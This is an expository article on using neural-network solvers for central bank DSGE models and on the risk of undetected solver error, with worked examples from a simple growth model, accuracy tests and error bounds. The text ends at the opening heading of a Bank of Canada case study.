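# Neural network solvers in central bank models and the risk of undetected errors

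## What it means to solve a central bank model, and why neural networks are used

A neural network solver is a numerical method for working out the behaviour implied by an economic model's equations. Since about 2020, economists, many of them at central banks, have used such solvers on models that older methods could handle only in simplified form. The result is an approximation. For most of these models nobody knows the exact answer, so an error in the approximation can affect a forecast or a policy simulation without anyone noticing.

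### What the models contain

A change in interest rates takes time to work, so a central bank has to decide today based on what it expects inflation and output to do over the next few years. Its staff use models to make those projections, to run scenarios such as a doubling of energy prices, and to compare policies. Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues write in *The ESCB forecasting models* that a model also helps keep the explanation of why inflation will rise or fall consistent, because all its parts have to fit the same set of equations.

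A structural model starts from people's decisions, whereas some other models only extrapolate statistical patterns. A structural model contains households that choose how much to spend and save, firms that set prices and invest, and a central bank that sets its interest rate by a rule. Further equations ensure that nobody spends more than they can earn or borrow, and that purchases equal supply. Random disturbances, which economists call shocks, move the economy in the model. The standard type is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In the 2024 survey that Angelini and colleagues report, four of 24 European central banks built their main projections on DSGE models, and 18 on "semi-structural" models, which combine theory with equations fitted to past data.

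In many semi-structural models, next quarter's values depend only on current and past values, so a computer can calculate them one quarter at a time. In a DSGE model, households and firms act on what they expect to happen, and their actions affect what happens. Solving the model means finding behaviour and expectations that are consistent with each other.

### One household's saving choice

Take a household that lives off its own grain. Each year it brings in a harvest, eats part of it and plants the rest, and the planted grain is used up in growing the next harvest. If it planted $K$ last year, this year's harvest is $zK^{\alpha}$, where $z$ stands for the weather and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, makes each extra sack of seed yield less than the one before. The household cares about consumption $C$ now and in all later years, but gives each year a little less importance than the year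 before, by a factor $\beta$. (In farm dress this is a growth model that William Brock and Leonard Mirman published in 1972. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, uses it to introduce neural network solvers.)

The planted grain $K$ and the weather $z$ are the state variables, the quantities that the household must know today to work out what can happen next. The weather is a state variable because a good year makes another good year somewhat more likely. The part of next year's weather that nobody can predict is the shock. If shocks stopped, the household would eventually reach the steady state, where it plants the same amount every year.

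How much should the household eat? At the best choice it cannot gain by moving a little consumption between this year and next, and the Euler equation puts this condition into symbols:

$$\frac{1}{C} = \beta\, E\!\left[\frac{\alpha z' K'^{\,\alpha-1}}{C'}\right]$$

Primes mark next year's values, and $E$ is the average over next year's possible weather. The left side is the loss from eating one unit less today, which is larger when the household is eating little. The right side is the expected gain, which is the extra harvest from one more unit of seed times the value of a unit of food next year, discounted by $\beta$.

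The unknown in this equation is not a number. It is a decision rule, a function that gives consumption for every possible combination of grain and weather. The rule also appears in the equation twice, since next year's consumption $C'$ comes from the same rule at next year's state. To test a candidate, divide through by the left-hand side and see what remains:

$$\text{residual} = 1 - \beta\, E\!\left[\frac{C}{C'}\,\alpha z' K'^{\,\alpha-1}\right]$$

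If $\alpha$ is one third and $\beta$ is 0.96, the rule "always plant 30 percent of the harvest" gives a residual of $1 - 0.32/0.30$, or about −0.067, in every state. The negative sign means that the household would gain more from planting an extra unit of seed than it would give up, so it is planting too little. Planting 32 percent instead makes the residual zero in every state, so that rule solves the model.

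Scheidegger notes that this formula no longer exists if part of the capital survives the year, as machines and buildings do, and that the model can then be solved only numerically. A realistic model also has wages, prices and interest rates that all depend on everybody's decisions, so the solver has to find many decision rules at the same time. Peralta-Alva and Santos (2012) write in *Analysis of Numerical Errors* that the vast majority of nonlinear models have no analytical solution, and that the algorithms economists use instead contain approximation errors.

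### Lines and grids

The standard method is perturbation. It starts from the solution at the steady state, which is easy to compute, and approximates the decision rule around that point with a straight line or a low-order polynomial. Perturbation is fast even for large models because it requires only the rule's slope at the steady state, plus its curvature for higher-order approximations.

The grain household shows what this costs. Near the steady state, one extra unit planted last year raises this year's planting by a third of a unit, and a line with that slope is the linear perturbation. If the household starts with a tenth less than its steady-state grain, the line is wrong by about 0.1 percent. If it starts with half, the error is 5 percent, and with only a tenth of the steady-state amount the line puts planting about 50 percent too high. (A line drawn in logarithms happens to fit this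 rule exactly, which is another piece of luck peculiar to the example.)

Errors that are small near the steady state but large far from it matter when the economy moves far from it. *Sequential solution for DSGE models with deep neural networks*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel, lists financial crises, energy price spikes, large changes in trade policy, and the lower bound on interest rates as cases where this happens. The lower bound puts a kink in the model because the central bank can no longer respond to a slump by cutting its rate once the rate reaches the bound. A straight line or smooth polynomial fitted at a steady state with positive interest rates does not capture that kink.

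Solver error, the gap between a model's computed solution and its true one, predates neural networks and can occur even in linear models. *Numerical stability analysis of linear DSGE models* compares seven ways of solving linear models and finds an economically significant loss of accuracy in the standard methods, including in a widely used monetary model.

The older alternative to perturbation is a grid. The economist picks a range for each state variable and marks points along it. The computer then improves a guess for the decision rule at every combination of points until the equations hold there, and interpolates between them. This gives a global solution, which is meant to be accurate far from the steady state as well as near it. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. With 10 points for each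 variable, two variables need 100 grid points and five need 100,000. Twenty need $10^{20}$, and Scheidegger calculates that storing a single number for each of those points would take about 800 billion gigabytes. Twenty is a modest number of state variables for a model with several sectors or countries, and in a model where households differ, the whole distribution of wealth is a state.

Most of those grid points would be wasted anyway. A grid fills a box, including corners the economy is very unlikely to reach, such as a full grain store after a run of terrible harvests. The states that a simulated economy visits in the long run, called its ergodic set, tend to form a thin, curved region of the box, often well under one percent of its volume even with a moderate number of state variables. A method that concentrated on this region would avoid much of the curse of dimensionality.

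### A network in place of the grid

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It is built from neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as an S-shaped one. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer adds up what it receives to produce the answer. For the grain household, the inputs would be $K$ and $z$, and the output would be consumption or the share of the harvest to plant. Changing the weights (the constants count as weights too) changes the shape of the function, and with enough neurons the function can bend almost anywhere.

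Neural networks attract economists because they grow slowly as state variables are added. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel got their best results on a small test model with two or three layers of 32 neurons each. A network with two such layers, two state variables and one decision has 1,185 weights. Increasing the number of state variables to 20 raises the count to 1,761, while a grid with 10 points per variable grows from 100 points to $10^{20}$.

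A short description of a function can still be inaccurate, and authors usually address this concern by citing the universal approximation theorem. It states that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, however small, some network with a single layer of neurons stays within that tolerance across the whole region. The theorem is of limited practical use because it doesn't give the number of neurons a particular model needs or a way to find the weights. Ordinary polynomials also have the same approximation property. The statistician Andrew Barron proved a stronger result for functions that are smooth enough in a particular sense. For these functions, the squared error of the best network shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, however many inputs there are. But this result also assumes the best possible weights, and no theorem establishes whether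 training gets close to them for a typical central bank model.

### The training loop

Training is the search for good weights. Fernández-Villaverde (2025), in *Deep Learning for Solving Economic Models*, describes the approach as minimising the residuals in a model's equilibrium conditions, and the usual loop goes like this:

1. The computer draws a batch of states, at first from a broad range around the steady state.
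2. It evaluates the network at each of them to get today's decisions, uses the model's equations to work out which states could follow, and evaluates the network again at those.
3. With today's and tomorrow's decisions in hand, it computes the residual of each equation at each state.
4. It squares the residuals and averages them. The resulting number is the loss.
5. It calculates, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
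6. After a number of such steps it simulates the model economy using the current network, takes the states along the simulated path as new material, and goes back to step 2.

The grain household is a small example with one weight, the share of the harvest to plant. At a share of 30 percent, the residual is −0.067 and the loss is its square, 0.0044. The slope of the loss at that point is about −0.47, so raising the share lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the share rises by 0.01 × 0.47, to about 30.5 percent, and the loss falls to 0.0025. Further steps move the share towards 32 percent. A real solver adjusts thousands of weights at once, and the residual then differs from state to state, so it matters a good deal which states the computer draws.

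*Deep learning for solving dynamic economic models* (Maliar, Maliar and Winant, 2021), one of the founding papers, replaced the fixed grid with such random draws. In small problems, the states came from a range chosen in advance. In large ones, they came from simulation, so that the training points gather on the ergodic set. The paper also addressed a problem in steps 3 and 4. The Euler equation involves an average over future shocks. If the residual is computed from only one random shock per state and then squared, the loss includes noise from that draw as well as the network's error, and training is directed at reducing both. Averaging over many shocks avoids this but is slow. Maliar and colleagues instead draw two independent shocks and multiply the two residuals together. Because the shocks are independent, the noise cancels on average, leaving the square of the expected residual.

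A central bank model has many equations, and training usually combines their errors into one loss. *Economics-Inspired Neural Networks with Stabilizing Homotopies* (2023) points out that this trades off errors between conditions that may have little in common, such as a household's saving choice and the requirement that supply equal demand. The total loss can be low even when one equation is badly violated, if the others are well satisfied. The paper proposes building the network so that markets clear whatever its weights are, which removes the market-clearing terms from the loss and makes the remaining errors easier to interpret.

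### Equations instead of data

Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel stress that training makes the network satisfy the model's equations rather than fit observed data. It therefore uses no inflation figures or household surveys. In ordinary machine learning, each example comes with a correct answer. Here the only target is for every residual to be zero, and the computer can generate as many examples as needed. The loss therefore measures how well the network solves the model, not whether the model resembles the economy.

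Machine-learning forecasts, by contrast, come from models trained on observations, such as past inflation or the large text and image collections that *Deep Learning for Economists* (Dell, 2025) reviews. Anyone can later compare these forecasts with what happened. A chatbot is trained on text and produces text, whereas a solver only turns numbers such as capital and productivity into numbers such as consumption.

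The training examples should come from the states the economy visits under the true decision rules, but finding those rules is the purpose of the training. The computer therefore generates examples by simulating the economy with its current rules, which are poor early in training. If those rules make the simulated household plant too little, it stays short of grain. Later rounds then contain few well-stocked farms, and the rule for well-stocked farms gets little correction. Scheidegger warns that early simulations can be unstable, reach impossible states such as negative consumption, or cover far too narrow a range. A flexible network may then reach a low loss on that narrow range and be wrong outside it.

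One shortcut is to simulate the first training states from a linear solution. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel object that the linear model may reach quite different states from the true one, and that the network would then have to learn nonlinear behaviour from data that assumes there is none. Their own procedure starts from the steady state and widens the range in stages. Scheidegger's more general precautions are to begin with a broad spread of states, keep training on some of the early ones, and check the residuals on a separate simulated path not used in training. This check catches a network that fits the training points too closely. It is weaker protection against a network whose simulations never reach the states a crisis would produce, because the same network generates the separate path.

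### What is opaque about a solver

A neural network solver is only partly a black box. An economist can feed any state into the trained network, read off the decision, and plot it against wealth or productivity. Because the model's equations are known, the economist can also compute each equation's residual at that state. A chatbot is much harder to check, because nobody can write down the conditions that the right answer to a question must satisfy.

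In the linear solution for the grain household, the coefficient of one third meant that planting one more unit last year leads to planting a third of a unit more this year. A reviewer who knows the economics can see when such a coefficient is too large. None of the 1,185 weights in the small network has a meaning like this. Two training runs with different random starting weights can end in entirely different weights that give nearly the same decisions. A reviewer therefore can't find a mistake by reading the weights, or tell where in the range of states the solution is weakest. The only way to find out is to test the network at particular states, which works only if someone thinks of the right ones.

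The result also depends on choices outside the economic model, namely the number of layers, the activation function, how the states are drawn and when training stops. *Deep Learning Solutions of DSGE Models* (Beck, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from the Central Bank of Luxembourg, shows on the standard growth model that such choices affect accuracy. *Generative economic modeling* (2025), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, describes the adjustments that deep learning needs for each model as often meticulous. Two competent teams could therefore solve the same equations and get different solver errors.

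### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a central bank's model projects that households will save 30 percent of their income, and they save something else. The model may be wrong, perhaps because real households can borrow and the modelled ones cannot. Its parameters may be wrong, perhaps because people are less patient than the assumed $\beta$ implies. Or the solution may be wrong, because the solver returned 30 percent when the model with those parameters implies 32. Only the third is solver error, but the forecaster sees the same 30 percent in all three cases.

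Data alone cannot separate these three errors. A forecast can miss for reasons other than the solver, and it can be accurate despite solver error if another error cancels it out. But solver error is the only one of the three that a bank can look for without waiting for economic outcomes, because the model's equations fully define the right answer, even where nobody can write it down.

Errors in the solution can also cause errors in the parameter estimates. Economists often estimate parameters by solving and simulating the model for many different values, then keeping the values that best match the data. Suppose real farms plant 32 percent of the harvest, and the solver's answer is always one percentage point too low. The estimation will then choose a household that should plant 33 percent, which means a $\beta$ of 0.99 instead of 0.96. The model now matches the data, but its households are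 far too patient, and the error affects any policy experiment that depends on patience. Peralta-Alva and Santos describe how numerical errors can bias parameter estimates in this way, and add that such errors may accumulate unexpectedly in models with an infinite horizon.

A small residual does not guarantee a small solver error. For the grain household, we can convert one into the other, and a residual of −0.067 means planting two percentage points too little. For richer models, Kubler and Schmedders (2005), in *Approximate versus Exact Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, found few results that relate solutions that satisfy the equations approximately to solutions that satisfy them exactly. Economists commonly restate the Euler equation residual as a percentage of consumption, called the Euler error. This makes the residual easier to interpret, but it still measures how badly the equation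 fails rather than how far the decision rule is from the true one.

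## Measuring solver error in a growth model with a known answer

Economists know the grain household's exact decision rule, which is to plant a share $\alpha\beta$ of every harvest, so they can put a deliberately wrong rule into the model and compare the residual with the damage it causes. With $\alpha = 0.36$ and $\beta = 0.99$, ordinary values for a quarterly model, the true share is 0.3564.

### From a saving rule to an Euler error

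Suppose a solver returns a rule that plants some other share $s$ of the harvest $Y$. The household eats $(1-s)Y$ now and $(1-s)Y'$ next period, and it plants $K' = sY$. One more unit of seed adds $\alpha Y'/K'$, or $\alpha Y'/(sY)$, to the next harvest. With these terms in place, the right-hand side of the Euler equation becomes

$$\beta\, E\!\left[\frac{\alpha Y'}{sY}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-s)Y'}\right] = \frac{\alpha\beta}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-s)Y}$$

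The next harvest cancels, and the weather goes with it. The left-hand side is $1/C$, where $C = (1-s)Y$, so the two sides differ by the factor $\alpha\beta/s$. To make them equal, with everything on the right held fixed, the household would have to consume $C^* = C \cdot s/(\alpha\beta)$. The Euler error is the gap between this amount and what the rule prescribes:

$$\text{Euler error} = \frac{C^*}{C} - 1 = \frac{s}{\alpha\beta} - 1$$

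For a solver that returns $s = 0.36$, the Euler error is $0.36/0.3564 - 1$, or 1.0 percent. The household then eats 64 percent of the harvest when it should eat 64.36 percent, so consumption is 0.56 percent too low. The Euler error is nearly twice that because it is calculated with the planted grain and next period's consumption held fixed, although both would change under the true rule.

In the long run, the solver's error is much larger for capital than for consumption. Steady-state capital under a share $s$ is $s^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which is 1.6 percent too high when $s$ is 0.36. Steady-state consumption is wrong by only 0.004 percent, because the household eats a smaller share of a larger harvest and the two effects almost cancel. Planting a share equal to $\alpha$ maximises long-run consumption, so consumption changes very little for shares near $\alpha$. Someone who checked only average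 consumption would think this solver nearly perfect. An accuracy check therefore has to measure the error in the quantity the bank will use.

### How small errors accumulate

The deviation reaches 1.6 percent because part of each period's 1.0 percent error carries over into the next. If the household starts at the true steady state, its capital is 1.0 percent too high after one period. In the next period, 36 percent of that gap remains and the rule adds another 1.0 percent, for a total of about 1.4 percent. The total settles at $1.0/(1-0.36)$, or about 1.6 percent. In general, if a share $\rho$ of any deviation carries over and the solver adds the same error $e$ every period, the deviation grows towards $e/(1-\rho)$.

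Errors in grain capital fade quickly. Slower variables, such as public debt or the capital stock of a modern economy, can have a persistence close to 0.99 per quarter, so an error of 0.1 percent each quarter eventually accumulates to $0.1/0.01$, or 10 percent. The deviation is about 1.1 percent after three years and 6.3 percent after 25, so a solver that is tolerable for a three-year projection can still be badly wrong about the economy's long-run average.

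This pessimistic calculation assumes that the errors all point the same way. If they were independent from one period to the next, the typical deviation would be only 0.7 percent. The pessimistic calculation is usually more relevant because a decision rule is a fixed function, so its error is the same whenever the economy returns to the same state, and a persistent economy stays near the same states for years.

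Peralta-Alva and Santos give a general version. Suppose the computed rule is never off by more than $\delta$, and suppose that two copies of the economy, started at different states and hit by the same shocks, move closer together by at least a factor $\gamma < 1$ per period on average. Then the long-run average of a simulated quantity is off by at most

$$\frac{L\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the most that the quantity can change per unit change in the state. The second condition does a lot of work. Peralta-Alva and Santos also describe an economy with three states in which anyone who starts in state 1 stays there forever. If an approximation error gives that economy even a minute chance of leaving state 1, and none of coming back, then in a long enough simulation it spends practically all its time elsewhere. Making the error smaller only delays this.

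### Converting a loss into percentages

Training reports usually give a loss rather than an Euler error. If the loss is a mean squared relative residual, its square root is the size of a typical residual. A loss of 0.00001 therefore means a typical residual of 0.0032, or about 0.3 percent. Cutting the loss by a factor of 100 cuts the typical residual only by a factor of 10.

The conversion depends on how the residual is scaled and on the utility function. A relative residual is the residual divided by today's marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption. If a program squares the residual without this division, the loss depends on the model's units and has no meaning as a percentage. The grain household has log utility, so a relative residual of 0.3 percent is an Euler error of about 0.3 percent. Many models use a parameter $\sigma$ for how quickly marginal utility falls as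 consumption rises (log utility is the case $\sigma = 1$). In these models, the Euler error is roughly the relative residual divided by $\sigma$, so with $\sigma = 4$ the same 0.3 percent residual would be an Euler error of about 0.08 percent.

Averaging over equations can hide one that is badly violated. With ten equations and a loss of 0.00001, nine may hold exactly while the tenth has a mean squared residual of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 1 percent.

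Averaging over states causes a similar problem, and for a central bank probably a more serious one. Suppose the error is 0.01 percent in 99 percent of states and 5 percent in the rest. The average error is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 5 \approx 0.06 \text{ percent}$$

which most economists would happily publish. The square root of the mean squared error is 0.5 percent for the same rule, since squaring gives large errors more weight, and the maximum is 5 percent. One quarter in a hundred is one quarter in 25 years. If those quarters are the financial crises, then a bank that runs a crisis scenario gets the 5 percent error.

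Random testing can also miss such states altogether. If the bad region accounts for one simulated state in a thousand, a test on 1,000 independently drawn states has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them.

Recent solvers reach low average errors on hard problems. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička, 2025) solves economies with many different households and firms, and its March 2026 version reports a mean error in the equilibrium conditions below 0.2 percent. That mean could still include a 5 percent error in one state out of a hundred if the others average 0.15 percent, so it has to be read alongside the upper percentiles and the maximum. The paper also addresses one cause of uneven accuracy. When training states come from simulation, a large change in the decision rule can move the simulated economy into a region that earlier training barely covered.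 The errors there are large, so the next adjustment is large too, and it may move the economy somewhere else again. The paper's networks take the history of recent shocks as input instead of capital and wealth. The model fixes the shocks' probabilities, so the distribution of inputs stays the same as the decision rule changes. The program still has to simulate capital and wealth to evaluate the loss.

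### Tests beyond the average residual

The most direct test of a solver is to compare its answer with a solution that economists already trust. Teaching materials use the grain model for this, for instance *Deep Equilibrium Nets*, a chapter of the script by Scheidegger. The test is easy because the right share of grain to plant is the same in every state, so a network that outputs this share only has to find one constant. Passing it is weak evidence that the solver would be accurate on a model with a kink at the lower bound on interest rates. Santos (1998), in *Accuracy of Numerical Solutions Using the Euler Equation Residuals*, objects more generally to testing an algorithm only on a special case with a known solution, because the error can change substantially at other parameter values.

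Where no formula exists, dynamic programming on a fine grid can provide the reference solution. This method repeatedly improves a guess for the value function, which is the household's best attainable lifetime utility from each state. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\beta$. Vigo and Santos (1995), in *Accuracy Estimates for a Numerical Approach to Stochastic Growth Models*, derived error bounds for a version of this method. Halving the distance between grid points cuts the bound on the value function's error to about a quarter and the bound on the decision rule's error to about half. Economists can compute the constants in these bounds. A neural network has no comparable setting that tightens an error bound by a known amount, but the grid method is feasible only for small models.

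In 1994, Wouter den Haan and Albert Marcet proposed a statistical test based on the fact that, under the true solution, nobody can predict the surprises that shocks cause. The tester simulates the computed solution and calculates each period's residual using the shock that occurred, rather than an average over possible shocks. If anything known beforehand, such as last period's capital, helps to predict these residuals, the solution is wrong. The den Haan–Marcet statistic combines the correlations between the residuals and such variables into one number. Its distribution is known for an exact solution, so the tester can judge whether the number is too large to be due to chance.

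The test result depends heavily on the length of the simulation. Suppose the residuals have a systematic part of 0.1 percent and random surprises with a standard deviation of 2 percent. Over 200 periods, the systematic part is less than one standard error from zero and the solution passes. Over 10,000 periods, it is five standard errors from zero and the same rule fails. Santos's more basic objection is that residuals can be unpredictable while the decision rule is far from the true one. Santos adds that computing the residuals directly is easy, so there is little need for a statistical test.

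A long simulation without correction tests whether errors accumulate. The tester starts the computed solution and a more accurate reference from the same state, applies the same shocks to both, and never resets one to the other. For the grain household with $s = 0.36$, the gap in capital would grow from 1.0 to 1.6 percent and stay there. If the tester reset capital to the true path every period, the measured gap would stay at 1.0 percent. Den Haan applied this idea to the rules that households use to forecast the economy in models with a wealth distribution. Without a reference solution, the tester can build a second path by computing consumption from the Euler equation at every step, with a careful average over next period's shocks, and check whether the two paths drift apart.

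Worst-case testing means searching for the largest residual anywhere in the state space. Kenneth Judd suggested in 1992 that economists compute Euler residuals over the whole space, which is feasible with two state variables but not with twenty. For a larger model, the computer can start from many states and move each one in the direction that raises the residual. Even a huge residual is harmless at a state the economy never reaches, so the bank learns more from the maximum over simulated states and from the residuals along the scenarios it intends to run.

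The last common test is to retrain the network from several sets of random starting weights. If two runs disagree by 2 percent at some state, at least one of them is wrong by 1 percent or more. But agreement doesn't prove that the runs are accurate. In an experiment by Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024), in *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, networks trained from 100 different starts consistently reached the same kind of wrong solution, with residuals close to zero.

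### What a small residual guarantees

A test based on residuals needs a theorem that relates their size to the error in the decision rule. Knowing that the error vanishes when the residual does is not enough. Suppose the error were the sixteenth root of the residual. A residual of $10^{-16}$, about the limit of precision in ordinary computer arithmetic, would then allow an error of 10 percent.

Santos (2000) ruled this out for an important class of models. In these models the largest error in the decision rule is at most proportional to the largest Euler residual, and the error in the value function is at most proportional to the residual squared. When the computed and true paths of the economy stay close together, the bound takes the form

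$$\max|\hat g - g| \;\le\; \frac{2H}{\eta(1-\beta)}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the true rule for next period's capital, $\hat g$ is the computed rule, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest residual, in units of marginal utility. $H$ limits how far apart the paths can drift, and $\eta$ measures the curvature of the household's objective.

Curvature matters because the slope of a nearly flat objective can be close to zero far from the optimum. Let the objective be $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}x^2$, which is highest at $x = 0$ and has slope $-\eta x$. A search that stops wherever the slope is within 0.001 of zero can be off by 0.001 if $\eta$ is 1, and by 10 if $\eta$ is 0.0001. The grain household illustrates the result for the value function. Planting 36 percent instead of 35.64 gives an Euler error of 1.0 percent, but the household would give up only about 0.004 percent of its consumption to have the right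 rule. Small mistakes near an optimum have very little effect on welfare, so welfare calculations can be accurate even when a forecast of investment is not.

The bounds are loose. In the 1998 working-paper version, Santos computes them for a growth model with log utility, 5 percent depreciation and $\beta = 0.99$. The constant that multiplies the residual is 1.6 million in the most general case and 428 if the paths stay close. Santos also estimated the constant numerically, by comparing several computed solutions with the most accurate one available, and got values between about 2 and 4. Suppose a network has a relative residual of 0.3 percent, which is about 0.01 in that model's units, where steady-state capital is about 2.4. A constant of 428 then allows an error larger than the entire capital stock, while a constant of 3.5 implies an error of about 1.5 percent. So at the accuracy that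 networks typically reach, the theorem justifies expecting the error to be proportional to the residual, but a usable estimate of its size depends on the numerical estimate of the constant, which Peralta-Alva and Santos call heuristic.

The calculation in *Estimating the Accuracy of Numerical Solutions to Dynamic Optimization Problems* (Reiter, 2000) is more targeted. For one starting state, it uses the Euler residuals along simulated paths to put a tight upper bound on the value lost by following the computed rule, and it doesn't require the exact solution.

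The assumptions behind Santos's theorem are harder to satisfy than its form suggests:

- The market outcome has to coincide with the choice of a single planner who maximises welfare.
- The objective has to be strongly concave, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number.
- The best choice has to lie in the interior of what is feasible, so that no borrowing limit or other constraint binds.

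Most models that a central bank would want to solve with a network break at least one of these. Distorting taxes and missing insurance markets break the first, and a household at its borrowing limit breaks the third. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička solve a model in which people also decide whether to retire early, which breaks the second. A worker may satisfy the Euler equation under a plan to keep working and also, with different savings, under a plan to retire, so the equation alone doesn't show which plan is better.

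Without a planner, there is no single objective whose curvature keeps an approximate optimum near the true one. An equilibrium among different households is a set of prices at which their plans are consistent with each other, and plans can be almost consistent at the wrong prices. For example, if excess demand in a market is $0.001 \times (p - 1)$, the market clears exactly at a price of 1, but excess demand is still only 0.001 at a price of 2.

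Kubler and Schmedders showed that this worry is justified for models with different households and incomplete financial markets, using a simple example in which an approximate equilibrium may be very far from any exact one. They propose treating the computed solution as the equilibrium of an economy with slightly different endowments and preferences. For the grain household, the difference is in technology. Planting 36 percent is exactly right on a farm where $\alpha$ is 0.3636 instead of 0.36, and nobody can measure $\alpha$ that precisely. For many purposes this is a good defence of an approximate solution. It is weaker if a small change in the economy moves its equilibrium a long way, because the bank's solution may then be far from the equilibrium of the economy it meant to model. Kubler (2011), in *Verifying Competitive Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, gives an example in which the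 distance stays large however small the errors are. The paper also derives a condition under which an approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one. For some models a computer can check this condition, which comes much closer to certifying the solution than any residual does.

Peralta-Alva and Santos describe two cases where ordinary checks would probably have missed a wrong solution. In one, a growth model, the tax on capital income falls from 10 percent to zero as the capital stock rises through a narrow range. The model has three steady states and no continuous decision rule. A standard method that looks for a continuous rule, run with 5,000 grid points, nevertheless converged after three iterations. The average residual was 0.0073, and the largest were around 0.06, confined to three tiny intervals. The computed economy had four extra steady states, and from many starting points it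 moved to the wrong place.

Their other case is an economy of overlapping generations, in which people live for two periods and trade two goods and a bond. In the exact equilibrium nobody holds bonds, and the relative price of the goods is either 1 or 7.9, depending on the previous period's shock. The solver's rule took only the current shock and current bond holdings as inputs, so it couldn't determine which price applied. Its residuals averaged about 0.00001, yet the mean price over 10,000 simulated periods was 7.3 instead of the correct 4.4. Neither calculation used a neural network, but a network with the same inputs would have the same problem, and standard networks are continuous functions too.

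### Paths that satisfy every Euler equation and are still wrong

Even a residual of exactly zero is not sufficient. Let the grain household change its planting share over time and call the share in period $t$ $s_t$. The Euler equation then links each share to the next:

$$s_{t+1} = 1 - \alpha\beta\,\frac{1-s_t}{s_t}$$

If the household starts by saving the true share of 35.64 percent, it saves that share forever. If it starts at 36 percent, the following shares are 36.6, 38.4, 42.8, 52.3, 67.5, 82.8, 92.6 and 97.2 percent. After eight periods it is eating less than 3 percent of the harvest. The Euler equation still holds exactly in each of these periods. The household always has a reason to save more, because it will be hungrier next period, when it will save even more.

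The transversality condition excludes such paths. It requires the discounted value of the household's capital to shrink to zero in the distant future, which for log utility means

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\beta^t\,\frac{K_{t+1}}{C_t} = 0$$

On the path above, this quantity eventually grows by a factor of about 2.8 per period. The household keeps accumulating grain whose value it never consumes.

Older methods impose the transversality condition indirectly. Perturbation selects the solution that doesn't explode, and a grid can exclude runaway capital if the economist puts its edges in the right place. The usual training loop does neither, because the loss contains only residuals at sampled states. Kahou and colleagues list ten earlier deep learning papers, including the one by Maliar, Maliar and Winant, and note that none of them imposes transversality directly or discusses the issue. The published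 solutions still generally look sensible, and *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance* attempts to explain why.

The explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some functions over others that fit equally well. When a network has far more weights than training points, it can represent infinitely many functions that satisfy the equations at those points, and training tends to produce a flat, smooth one. In a growth model, the path that violates transversality heads for a capital stock 10 to 20 times the correct steady state. That path is much steeper than the correct one, so a bias towards flat functions makes training less likely to produce it.

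Kahou and colleagues tested this on models with known solutions. For a growth model with a single capital stock, they trained networks with tens of thousands of weights on just 30 points in time, without the transversality condition or the steady state. Over 100 random starts, the networks reproduced the correct path almost to numerical precision in the short and medium run, and the median error in capital stayed below 0.1 percent even beyond the training period. Training on only the first ten periods, long before the economy settles down, still gave short-run errors of a fraction of a percent. A version of the model with two stable steady states also worked. From each starting point the solution went to the appropriate one, with mistakes only near the boundary between their regions. (Models with a lower bound on interest rates can have several equilibria as well.)

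They then trained the network to output consumption instead of next period's capital, and calculated capital from the budget constraint. The two versions are mathematically equivalent. But consumption sinks towards zero on the wrong path, so the wrong consumption function is about as flat as the correct one and smaller, and the bias now favoured it. The consumption networks violated transversality in all cases, yet their Euler errors were, if anything, smaller than those of the capital networks that had found the right solution. An economist who compared losses to choose between the two versions could easily have picked the wrong one.

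The resulting advice is to have the network output a quantity that would explode if transversality failed, such as marginal utility or, in many cases, capital. This is easy to apply in a model with one capital stock, but it is less obvious which quantities would explode when there are many assets and many kinds of household.

Some theory supports the reassuring results. Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics*, study kernel methods, which build a function as a weighted sum of fixed curves centred on the training points. They prove that, under certain conditions, the kernel solution approaches the smoothest path that satisfies the model's equations as the number of points grows. For a simple asset-pricing model, they also prove that the smoothest path is the one that meets the long-run condition. For neural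 networks, they rely on experiments because a network's inductive bias is hard to describe formally. Fernández-Villaverde (2025), in *Deep Learning in Economics*, claims more broadly that deep networks find the most regular function that fits the data, and applies this claim to DSGE models. If he is right, the consumption experiment shows that the most regular function may not be the correct solution.

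The models in these experiments are also deterministic and very small. Kahou and colleagues chose them so that correct answers would be available, and they caution against rushing to use machine learning on models that have no reference solution. They add that their solutions are not quite stable. The small deviations hardly affect a forecast over a few years, but they accumulate in a long simulation, and the simulated steady state or ergodic set may be wrong. Many solvers take their training states from such simulations. Running the trained rule forward and checking that capital settles down would immediately show which consumption networks had failed. In a large model, this check covers only the starting points that someone tries, and Kahou and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to verify the condition from every possible starting point.

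## The Bank of Canada model solved with deep learning

In 2009 and 2010 the Bank of Canada held its interest rate at 0.25 percent, which it then considered the lowest possible level. Its staff ran their main model as a linear approximation, which is least reliable in such conditions. A slide presentation by Lepetyuk, Maliar and Maliar (2017) describes a working group that the Bank set up to find global solutions to its large models and check whether the linear solutions were misleading.

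Vadym Lepetyuk, who worked at the Bank, and the academics Lilia and Serguei Maliar solved a reduced version of the model twice. *Should Central Banks Worry About Nonlinearities of their Large-Scale Macroeconomic Models?* (2017) approximated the decision rules with polynomials and concluded that global methods would not significantly improve the Bank's analysis. *When the U.S. catches a cold, Canada sneezes* (2020) switched to a neural network because the polynomials had failed to converge with shocks of realistic size.

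### A smaller ToTEM

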